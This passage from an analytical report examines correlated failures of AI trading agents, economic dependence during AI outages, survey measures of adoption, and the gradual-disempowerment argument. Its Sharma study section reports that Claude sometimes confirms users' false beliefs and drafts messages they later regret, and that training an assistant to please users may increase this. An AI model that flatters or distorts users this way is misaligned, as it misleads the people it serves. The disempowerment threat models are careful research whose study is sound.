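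Kohli's figures depend on how prices are assumed to respond to selling. The main model assumes that the effect on prices grows with the square root of the amount sold, which almost guarantees that losses rise more slowly than adoption. In a harsher version, where prices respond in proportion to the amount sold and every agent has safety rules, losses more than tripled as the agents' share rose from 5% to 20%. The finding that losses rise with adoption is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how fast they rise. Under the main assumptions, there is no threshold at which the market suddenly becomes unstable, and agents do some damage even at a share of 1%.

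### When a few traders are enough

The 2010 Flash Crash shows that a correlated failure doesn't require agents throughout the economy. Ross and colleagues attribute the crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, to trading algorithms that had similar rules of thumb and began to act in unison. No language models were involved, and few ordinary businesses used such algorithms. The traders that used them were connected through prices, so each sale gave the others a reason to sell.

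The crash of October 1987 is better evidence that a few participants can cause a crash. Kohli notes that between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares were under "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling as prices fell, and that a handful of institutions did a large part of the selling. In the variance formula, this corresponds to a small N with very large participants. The selling also affected investors who had never used portfolio insurance.

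Correlated failure therefore needs broad adoption where firms are small and separate, as in the hiring example, but a few deployers can cause it where large firms trade in one market. In both cases, the risk depends on how much of the activity the correlated agents control. A provider outage could also stop many firms at once, though the harm would then depend mostly on how well they could manage without their agents.

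### What financial regulators have proposed

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned in November 2026 that reliance on AI models in trading could produce herd-like behaviour, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He is concerned about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a related warning that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw money at once, so agents that reach the same conclusion in the same minute could make a run faster and larger.

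Reuters reports that in a Federal Reserve survey published days earlier, 87% of the contacts surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. They pointed to cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices. The 87% figure doesn't measure concern about correlated agents.

The UK has the most specific proposal. Reed and colleagues report that Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. Stress tests examine how financial firms would cope with an imagined crisis. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes AI turmoil as one option for the Bank of England's next "system-wide exploratory scenario". This kind of exercise tests how firms would react to one another as well as to the shock. The Bank had not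 decided by late October, and its current exercise, on private markets, will not finish until 2027. A system-wide AI test therefore looks unlikely by the end of 2026.

The system-wide format suits the problem because, as Ross and colleagues point out, a model can do well on every individual test and still add to a shared failure. A bank testing its own agent would find that the agent sold sensibly in a falling market, but could not know that 50 other banks' agents had sold in the same minute. However, the system-wide test will be only as good as the firms' knowledge of how their agents behave, and an agent may respond differently in a real crisis.

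Reed and colleagues expect the UK to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would subject them to some financial regulation. In June the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, called on institutions to create safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). In the US, federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

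Proposed remedies also differ. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared AI model and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. They base this on a mathematical model with illustrative parameters, and part of the conclusion follows from an assumption that no review can catch an irreversible action before it happens. Kohli would instead start with the agents' selling rules, which better fits a sudden sell-off. Limiting dependence better fits a hidden flaw in a popular model, so a regulator worried about both risks would need both measures.

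### Measuring the approach of a correlated failure

The variance formula suggests what to watch. Suppose correlated agents make a share s of all decisions of some consequential kind, such as trades or loan approvals. If many firms of similar size are involved, the standard deviation of the fraction of all decisions that fail because of those agents is approximately:

s × √(r × p(1 − p))

Doubling the agents' share of the market doubles the standard deviation of failures, while the correlation would have to quadruple to have the same effect. The share is therefore the best single measure for tracking this risk, though the correlation could rise without any new adoption. Suppose better models cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.25% but raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.4. Average failures would fall by three quarters, so the technology would look safer in most years. But the standard deviation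 would stay the same, leaving people no better protected from a bad year.

No current survey measures the share of consequential decisions made by correlated models; surveys usually count users. Kohli cites one from March 2026 in which 62% of 938 US investors used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Even the smaller figure includes people who ask a chatbot and then make up their own minds. Kohli had to guess that agents make up between 1% and 15% of the market, and the simulated losses more than triple across that range. That uncertainty carries over to any forecast of when a correlated failure will happen.

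Financial supervisors could predict these losses better than a survey could. Kohli tested several warning signs on 240 simulated economies, using the first half of each run to predict losses in the second. The agents' share of the market accounted for 23% of the variation in losses, while provider concentration accounted for none. An index combining the total trading of all agents with public prices accounted for 56%. Investment platforms could supply that trading total without revealing any client's trades, by adding up encrypted figures. Hiring and lending have no shared market price that a regulator could use to detect firms making the same mistake, so the regulator would have to compare their decisions directly.

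## AI use by US firms: economic dependence

Unlike a correlated failure, which requires many agents to make the same mistake, economic dependence can cause harm even if the agents make no mistakes. The danger is that they stop working and nobody can take over in time. This risk is usually thought to need broad adoption. Surveys of ordinary firms track adoption, but their results disagree widely, and most of them count the firms that use AI, which is a poor measure of how much an economy would suffer if its agents stopped working.

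### Output lost in an outage

Let s be aggregate adoption (the share of work that agents do) and u the fraction of that work that nobody can take over in time. Then:

output lost during an outage = s × u

| Share of work done by agents (s) | Part nobody can switch in time (u) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 80% | 32% |

Heavy use of agents creates little dependence if there are good backups. If agents do 40% of the work but backups keep the share of that work left undone in an outage (u) at 10%, an outage reduces output by only 4%. But if agents go from doing 5% of the work to 40% while u rises from 50% to 80%, agents' share grows eightfold and the loss grows almost thirteenfold, from 2.5% to 32% of output.

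Plausibly, u would rise along with s. A firm that has relied on agents for years may no longer employ anyone who knows the job, and other providers may not have room for new customers. If three equal providers share a market and one fails, the other two each need 50% more capacity to replace it.

The value of u also depends on how long the outage lasts. Hardly anyone can switch within ten minutes, but most firms could within a year. Short outages have little effect on annual output even when u is high. Three hours is 0.15% of a 2,000-hour working year, so a 32% loss for that long lowers annual output by about 0.05%, and people can catch up on some of the work later. A 32% loss for a month would lower it by about 2.7%. Dependence is most serious where an interruption could be long or the work can't wait.

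### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, a chatbot from SpaceXAI, all failed on the same Thursday. Anthropic's outage is the best documented. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the company's status page, which shows that Anthropic began investigating at 13:26 UTC, released a fix at 16:06 and closed the incident at 16:23. The fault affected seven Claude models, Claude's website, Claude Code and the programming interface that other companies' software uses. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also had errors, and some users had to pair their phones with it again.

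For the first 77 minutes of Claude's outage that morning, its users could still have switched to ChatGPT. OpenAI's trouble started at 10:43 a.m. Eastern time (14:43 UTC), according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, and the two outages overlapped for at most 100 minutes. Cornelißen's claim that people working with coding agents had nothing to switch to, because the three obvious alternatives were unavailable at once, is therefore true of only part of the morning.

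Google's Gemini may also have been available as a fallback. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists Gemini among the services that failed and says the companies confirmed the disruptions, but it is an AI-generated summary. eWeek reports only user complaints about Gemini and says Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

There is no public evidence that the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages had a common cause. An OpenAI spokesperson blamed "a routing error", according to eWeek. The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* concludes that buying from several providers doesn't guarantee continuity. A firm can also depend on a provider indirectly, as PocketOS did when it used a Cursor agent that an Anthropic outage could have stopped.

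Nobody seems to have measured how much the outages reduced output. Programmers who could still write code themselves may have lost little more than speed. The case shows that several providers can fail together, which raises u, but it provides almost no evidence about s.

Outages have become more common, at least by one measure. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. Across four AI services, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. User growth could explain some of the rise if Ookla calculated each service's usual number of complaints over the whole period. Frequent short outages might limit dependence, since a firm that loses its agents every few weeks has a reason to keep a backup.

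### Why surveys range from 18% to 78%

The US Census Bureau runs the most representative survey of American firms, contacting about 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses these data and reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. It then rose faster, reaching 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to the survey results tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

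Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that had done so rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series overstates the growth in AI use.

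In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to change the question again, this time to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording has had no obvious effect so far. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, close to the last one under the old wording.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with two other American surveys from November 2025. In one, executives' answers implied that 78% of the workforce was at firms that used AI. In the other, 41% of workers said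 they used generative AI, which produces text or images, at work.

How surveys weight firms explains some of the gap. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs. If all of those firms and no others used AI, measured adoption would be 0.9% in a survey that counted every firm equally and 56% in one that weighted firms by employment. Actual adoption is also higher among large firms. Willison's averages of recent Census results are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

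But weighting can't explain most of the gap. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the result rose from 18% to only 32%, far below the executives' 78% on a similar weighting. The rest probably comes from what the surveys asked and who replied. The Census question covers only the past two weeks, and Allen suggests that its respondents may still think mainly of substantial uses. Executives may know more about their firms than the people who answer the Census survey. They may also feel pressure to report using AI.

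Payment data measure AI adoption without relying on what people report. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that 55.9% of its customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. However, Ramp's customers are not typical of American firms, and the data miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

| Source | Period | Measure | Result |
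|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | US firms using AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Bonney and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | Nov 2025 | US workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Firms using AI, according to executives in four countries | 69% |
| Allen | Nov 2025 | Share of US workforce at firms using AI, according to executives | 78% |
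| Kent Applied | Late Sept–early Oct 2026 | US firms using AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Benaich | Sept 2026 | Ramp's US customers paying for AI | 55.9% |

The employment-weighted figures are better than a simple count of firms for estimating dependence, because they are closer to a share of work. They are still only upper limits, since an employee counts towards the 78% if anyone at the firm uses AI.

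### From using AI to running agents

A firm that only uses a chatbot to draft advertisements uses AI but not agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked about agents separately in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the figure stayed at 22%.

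A firm that is "scaling" agents in one function may still be using them in only a small part of its business. No more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any one function. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries and wasn't designed to represent ordinary American firms.

Respondents also differ over what counts as an agent. Of 2,005 decision-makers at large companies surveyed by the consultancy Genpact, 79% said they had agents in production, but only 20% said they used them broadly and consistently. Genpact's research lead acknowledged that some respondents could have counted chatbots as agents, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*. The 20% figure is probably more useful for judging dependence, since a company could easily do without an agent that one department is trying out.

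Stein's study of agent tools, which doesn't rely on managers' accounts, suggests that agents mostly work on software. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and the servers that mainly offered such tools had 90% of the downloads. Finance, business management and customer service together made up 18% of tools but about 5% of downloads. Few public tools served high-stakes work outside finance, and those for high-stakes occupations tended to cover the less critical tasks. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

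Stein's data show what agents can do and what developers are trying out, but not what firms rely on. A download counts even if no one uses the tool afterwards. The data also exclude private tools, so they could miss a bank that runs much of its back office through agents.

None of these sources measures s, but several suggest that it was small at the start of 2026. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week, and that time isn't the same as work that agents do alone. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the AI-using firms in the Census data used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist workers with their tasks. The 5% in the first row of the outage table may therefore be too high for the typical firm.

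The employment results are more relevant to u. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of respondents to the Census survey said AI had not changed their total employment over the past six months. If firms still employ the people who used to do the work, those people can resume it.

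A firm can come to depend on AI without cutting staff, if its staff forget how to do a job or stop training newcomers in it. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more functions and investing more in the change to AI were more likely to report job cuts, so u may rise as use deepens. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product because coding agents could help them build it in-house. If few people at the firm understand the resulting code, the firm may need agents to maintain it, and it will have no vendor to help.

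### Estimating when half of firms will use AI

Forecasters often assume that a technology spreads along a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point and slowly again near the end. If p is the share of firms using AI, then on this curve ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, rises by the same amount every year and equals zero when half of firms use AI.

In the Census data from the turn of the year, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months. If that expectation is right, the log odds of use would rise by 0.25 in six months, from −1.52 to −1.27. At that rate, they would reach zero, meaning half of firms use AI, after about three years. If only 20% of firms used AI six months later, the log odds would rise by 0.13, and reaching half would take almost six years. A difference of two percentage points in one result therefore changes the projected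 date by nearly three years. The survey's noise is not much smaller than two percentage points, since the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two consecutive surveys early in 2026.

The table shows how the date changes with the data and assumptions. In the rows that start from 18% or 32%, the starting date is mid-December 2025.

| Data and assumptions | Half reached |
|---|---|
| 18%, then 22% six months later | End of 2028 |
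| 18%, then 20% six months later | Autumn 2031 |
| Census results from November 2025 (17.3%) and May 2026 (19.5%) | Autumn 2030 |
| Census results from May (19.5%) and October 2026 (24.6%) | Spring 2028 |
| 18%, then 22%, but use never exceeds 60% of firms | Start of 2030 |
| 32% weighted by employment, growing at the same rate as the first row | Mid-2027 |

The faster curve has been accurate so far. It gives 24.7% for early October 2026, close to the actual result of 24.6%, while the slower curve gives 21.3%. This is some evidence for the end of 2028, but a forecaster using only the results up to May would have said 2030.

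Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. Allen notes that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use reached that level by the end of June. The Economic Innovation Group observes that expected use began rising faster in August 2024 and actual use followed about six months later. Firms expected 22% to be using AI around mid-2026, and actual use reached that level slightly late, in August. Expectations about jobs have been less reliable. The share of McKinsey's respondents who predicted AI-related staff cuts in 2025 was about double the share who reported them a year later.

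The larger problem is that none of these dates marks when the economy would become dependent on agents. Suppose half of all work is done at firms that use AI, and agents do a tenth of the work at those firms. Then s is only 5%, and if u is 50%, an outage would reduce output by 2.5%. For s to reach 40% with every firm using AI, agents would have to do 40% of the work at the average firm. Forecasting dependence would require trends in both s and u, and no survey has published either.

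### How fast ordinary firms could come to depend on agents

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and the slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it clearly raised productivity, because owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

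They give further reasons to expect delay. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, so an AI system can't read it. Safety concerns and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting users without measuring how much they use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The same objection applies to the Census figures. The 1.5 hours a week among executives and the flat 22% at smaller organizations in McKinsey's survey suggest that it still applied at the start of 2026. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents also said that operating costs had limited their use of AI.

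The evidence against them is mostly that adoption is growing quickly. The share of American firms using AI rose by five percentage points between May and October 2026, more than twice the rise in the previous six months. The share of large organizations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. According to Stein, downloads of the servers that provide agent tools grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year, though from a very low base and mainly among developers.

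AI may also speed up some of the adjustment that made electrification slow. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. These servers connect agents to other software, one of the tasks that slow adoption. This evidence weakens the comparison with factories but doesn't refute it, because reorganizing a hospital or an insurance company involves much more than connecting software.

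Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better on how deeply ordinary firms use AI than on how many use it. Since s depends on both, the Census figure could rise rapidly while dependence grows slowly. But their argument concerns the transformation of whole economies, and dependence might arise without such a transformation.

### Dependence through a few critical firms

The focus on typical firms assumes that each firm's loss stays roughly in proportion to its size. A payment processor or a power company is different because other firms stop when it does. Suppose one critical company does 1% of an economy's work, its agents do half of that, and nobody can switch 80% of the agents' work in time. When the agents stop, the company loses 40% of its output, a direct loss of 0.4% of the economy's. Now suppose firms that do another 20% of the economy's work need the company's service, have no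 alternative and lose output in the same proportion:

total loss = 0.4% + (20% × 40%) = 8.4%

In this invented example, agents do only 0.5% of the economy's work. Causing the same loss through ordinary firms, with u at 50% and no such knock-on effects, would require agents to do about 17% of all work. A survey of the median firm would not detect this danger.

Recent failures show how much can stop when one supplier fails, although nobody has shown that agents were to blame. In mid-November 2026 an outage at Microsoft took down its Office software. Hanna and Muldowney's *Why is Everything Breaking?* says that 430 million workers in 70 countries couldn't work for a whole day, which must be an overstatement, since most people can do part of their job without Office. Around the same time, the Federal Aviation Administration halted all US flights for several hours, which officials eventually blamed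 on a newly installed fibre-optic cable. If agents ran such a system and nobody else could run it, the failure of an AI provider could have a similar effect.

Critical industries also tend to have more of the large firms that adopt AI early. In Bonney and colleagues' data, between 50% and 60% of very large firms in finance, information and professional services already used AI at the turn of the year. But a bank that uses AI only for marketing doesn't depend on it for payments. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, safety concerns should delay agents longest in areas like payments and power grids. Many firms still don't let agents change live systems without human review.

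Finance is the most likely early exception. Stein counted 47 public servers that let agents make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Cloud companies are another candidate, because their work is largely software, where agents are most common. They could also create a circular dependence if an AI provider rents its computers from a cloud company whose engineers need that provider's agents to repair faults. A cloud failure could then disable the agents needed to fix it. There is less evidence about utilities, and few of the public tools in Stein's data seem to relate to their work.

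A few deployers could therefore create economic dependence if each does work that others can't replace. They needn't give their agents unusually permissive access. A bank could review every payment its agents prepare and still depend on them if it had enough staff left to check the payments but far too few to prepare them.

Stein notes that some regulators already monitor how much critical firms rely on a few language models. To estimate dependence, they would also need to know how long each firm could manage without its agents. A bank could find out by switching its agents off for a day and recording which work stopped. It would have to repeat the test every year or so, because staff who can take over today may have left or lost the skill by the next outage.

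## Gradual disempowerment: human influence lost through widespread replacement

In gradual disempowerment, people lose their say over what AI agents' work is for, even while the agents keep working, perhaps very well. This differs from an outage, which harms a bank that can't prepare its own payments without its agents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that even if every AI system does as it is told, people and organisations could hand over one role after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take the roles back.

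### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, though often badly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers earn their money by doing work that somebody needs. A government that wants tax revenue and capable soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders.

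The next premise is that AI can take over these roles. Earlier machines did narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do both, along with most of the new jobs people might otherwise move into. Wages would then stop being people's main source of income. Consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US GDP, would matter less unless governments redistributed money on an unprecedented scale.

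Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the damage. If AI systems could produce and spread ideologies by themselves, that limit would weaken.

Anyone who holds back is then at a competitive disadvantage. A firm that insists on human review may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear one that doesn't. Employers also avoid minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they use AI instead of people. The process can start before AI is good enough to do the work, because students have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to take over. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to automate.

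The last premise is that people can't rely on one institution to correct another. Voters might try to protect wages by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If a government replaces lost wages with welfare payments, for example, people come to rely for income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

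Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay prosperous but have little influence. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### Which steps need broad adoption

| Step in the argument | Adoption it needs |
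|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | None |
| AI replaces people's work, taxes and spending | AI does a large share of all work |
| Competition punishes those who hold back | Enough adopters to set the pace, or one strong rival |
| Influence lost in one area weakens control of others | Possibly a few rich companies or one government |
| People can't reverse the change anywhere | Adoption in most major economies, or control by force |

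Replacement is the step that most clearly needs broad adoption. A government loses almost nothing if one accountant stops paying income tax, but it would have to find a new source of revenue if half the workforce did. Competition then drives further adoption, because holding back becomes a greater disadvantage as more rivals automate. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limits on AI would work poorly if only some countries imposed them. The most powerful economies might then be those where people had the least influence.

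Culture is a partial exception. *Memetic Capture* (2026) says disempowerment begins there, because culture is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. If so, a handful of companies with many users could matter more than thousands of ordinary firms. But the evidence that culture comes first is weak. *Memetic Capture* claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies, but cites only one source for this, from 2014.

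### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year and is considering closing its universities. Closing them would save 3 units a year but eventually cut people's earnings, and therefore the tax they pay, by 10%. The table uses these invented numbers to compare the decision before and after AI takes over most work.

| | Tax from people | Tax from AI profits | Tax lost by closing universities | Money saved | Net effect on the budget |
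|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| After | 15 | 85 | 1.5 | 3 | +1.5 |

The government is equally rich in both rows, but in the second row it gains money by neglecting its citizens' education. That shift requires AI to produce a large share of the economy's output, but most firms don't have to use AI, because the taxable profits could come from a few very large companies.

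Political scientists already study countries like this, which they call rentier states because their governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token (the word fragment that language models process), says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Their situation looks more like relative disempowerment.

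Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a government's source of revenue doesn't alone determine whether it answers to its people. Voters can still remove a government that closes universities, even if closing them pays. But Norway's government still needs its people's work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen if that need disappeared. A tax on AI tokens could fund help for people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't restore that need, and it would increase the share of revenue that comes from AI.

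### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for an individual form of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They used an automated tool to rate the conversations while protecting users' privacy. The ratings covered three ways in which a conversation could lead someone astray:

- Reality distortion: the user could come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms a fantasy of persecution.
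- Value judgment distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user lets Claude make or carry out a personal decision, for example by sending romantic messages that it wrote word for word.

Severe cases were rare. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample, had the potential for severe reality distortion, the most common kind. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which Sharma and colleagues count as a risk factor for harm rather than as disempowerment itself.

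These rates mostly describe potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. But some transcripts show that users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users also rated conversations with such cases more favorably than average. This somewhat supports the competition premise, because a company that trains its assistant to please users could unintentionally make these cases more common.

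Sharma and colleagues link their findings to gradual disempowerment through teams of people and AI. They expect people to compete with such teams before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If the teams win on efficiency but their work doesn't reflect their human members' values, important work could drift away from what people want. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the study didn't test whether such teams win or whether their work drifts. Two of the study's four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the link isn't an independent endorsement of that paper.

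The study is better evidence about chatbots' effects on individuals than about human influence over institutions. Someone who takes bad relationship advice from Claude can still vote and go on strike. The low rates also aren't very reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because a clerk whose employer replaces him with an agent loses influence at work without having a conversation that researchers could rate.

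### The falling US labour share

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. In the United States it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Another measure, employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6%, while the share going to corporate profits was a record high (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

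If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labour's share of income should fall. It has fallen in the US, but mostly too early for AI agents to have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least two thirds of the drop since 1960 therefore happened before anyone could use an AI agent. Kulveit and colleagues use a different measure and describe labour's share of US GDP as stable at around 60% for over a century, so conclusions about the trend can depend heavily on the choice of series.

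The latest quarter looks more like automation. Output outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked didn't change. But one quarter is weak evidence, and the Bureau's first estimate of productivity growth for that quarter was 3.6%. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

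A fall in labour's share of income, even one caused by AI, wouldn't by itself show that people were losing influence. Profits go to shareholders, who are people or institutions acting for people. A lower labour share may mean that owners have gained power over workers, a serious problem but a different one from humanity losing control. People also influence governments in ways that don't depend on their pay, such as voting.

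Someone watching wages could also see little cause for concern until late in the process. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task.

### Whether people would resist

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out people's reactions, including resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

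Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies, so AI should spread at different speeds and have different effects in these places. People who expect AI to replace them may even act before it is powerful enough to do so. Jedlička calls a reaction large enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity".

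Reuters reports that the November 2026 US midterm elections swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI build-out, which is some evidence that voters are not passive.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and they think intervention is still possible. Their best reply to Jedlička is that people may lose the means to resist. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios needed their scripts, and they would have much less if AI could write equally good ones. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, even though their employers still needed plenty of workers.

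Differences between countries help only if a cautious country can remain secure and prosperous beside less cautious ones. Governments may also be focused on other problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an imagined scenario, set around 2049, in which leaders rush from one visible crisis to the next while people's economic role slowly shrinks. Elections continue, but representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend. As a scenario, it shows only how resistance might fail.

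The two sides partly agree. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them, and that society's ability to correct itself might fail against AI more intelligent than people. The critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it gives less reason to think that the opposition would succeed.

### Serious harm without permanent loss

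In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause large social harms, including job losses in particular occupations, greater inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They call these harms "extremely serious" but unlikely to be existential. They also say Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk relies too much on attackers, whereas they are concerned about the ordinary workings of capitalism.

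Gradual disempowerment would not happen if two of their predictions came true. They expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI. They also expect automated work to become cheap, so that people move to tasks AI can't yet do, including tasks that don't exist today. To limit the harms, they recommend protecting the free press, keeping labour markets fair and making powerful AI widely available so that a few companies don't control it.

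The disagreement depends largely on whether people will always be better than AI at some valuable work. Electricity and computers left people plenty to do, but neither could learn the new jobs it created, whereas AI might. Competition also threatens the job of checking AI, since a firm that checks less can undercut one that checks carefully, at least until something goes wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to predict what will follow the world they describe. Their forecast of slow change over decades is therefore compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. Slow change would still help by giving governments and unions more time.

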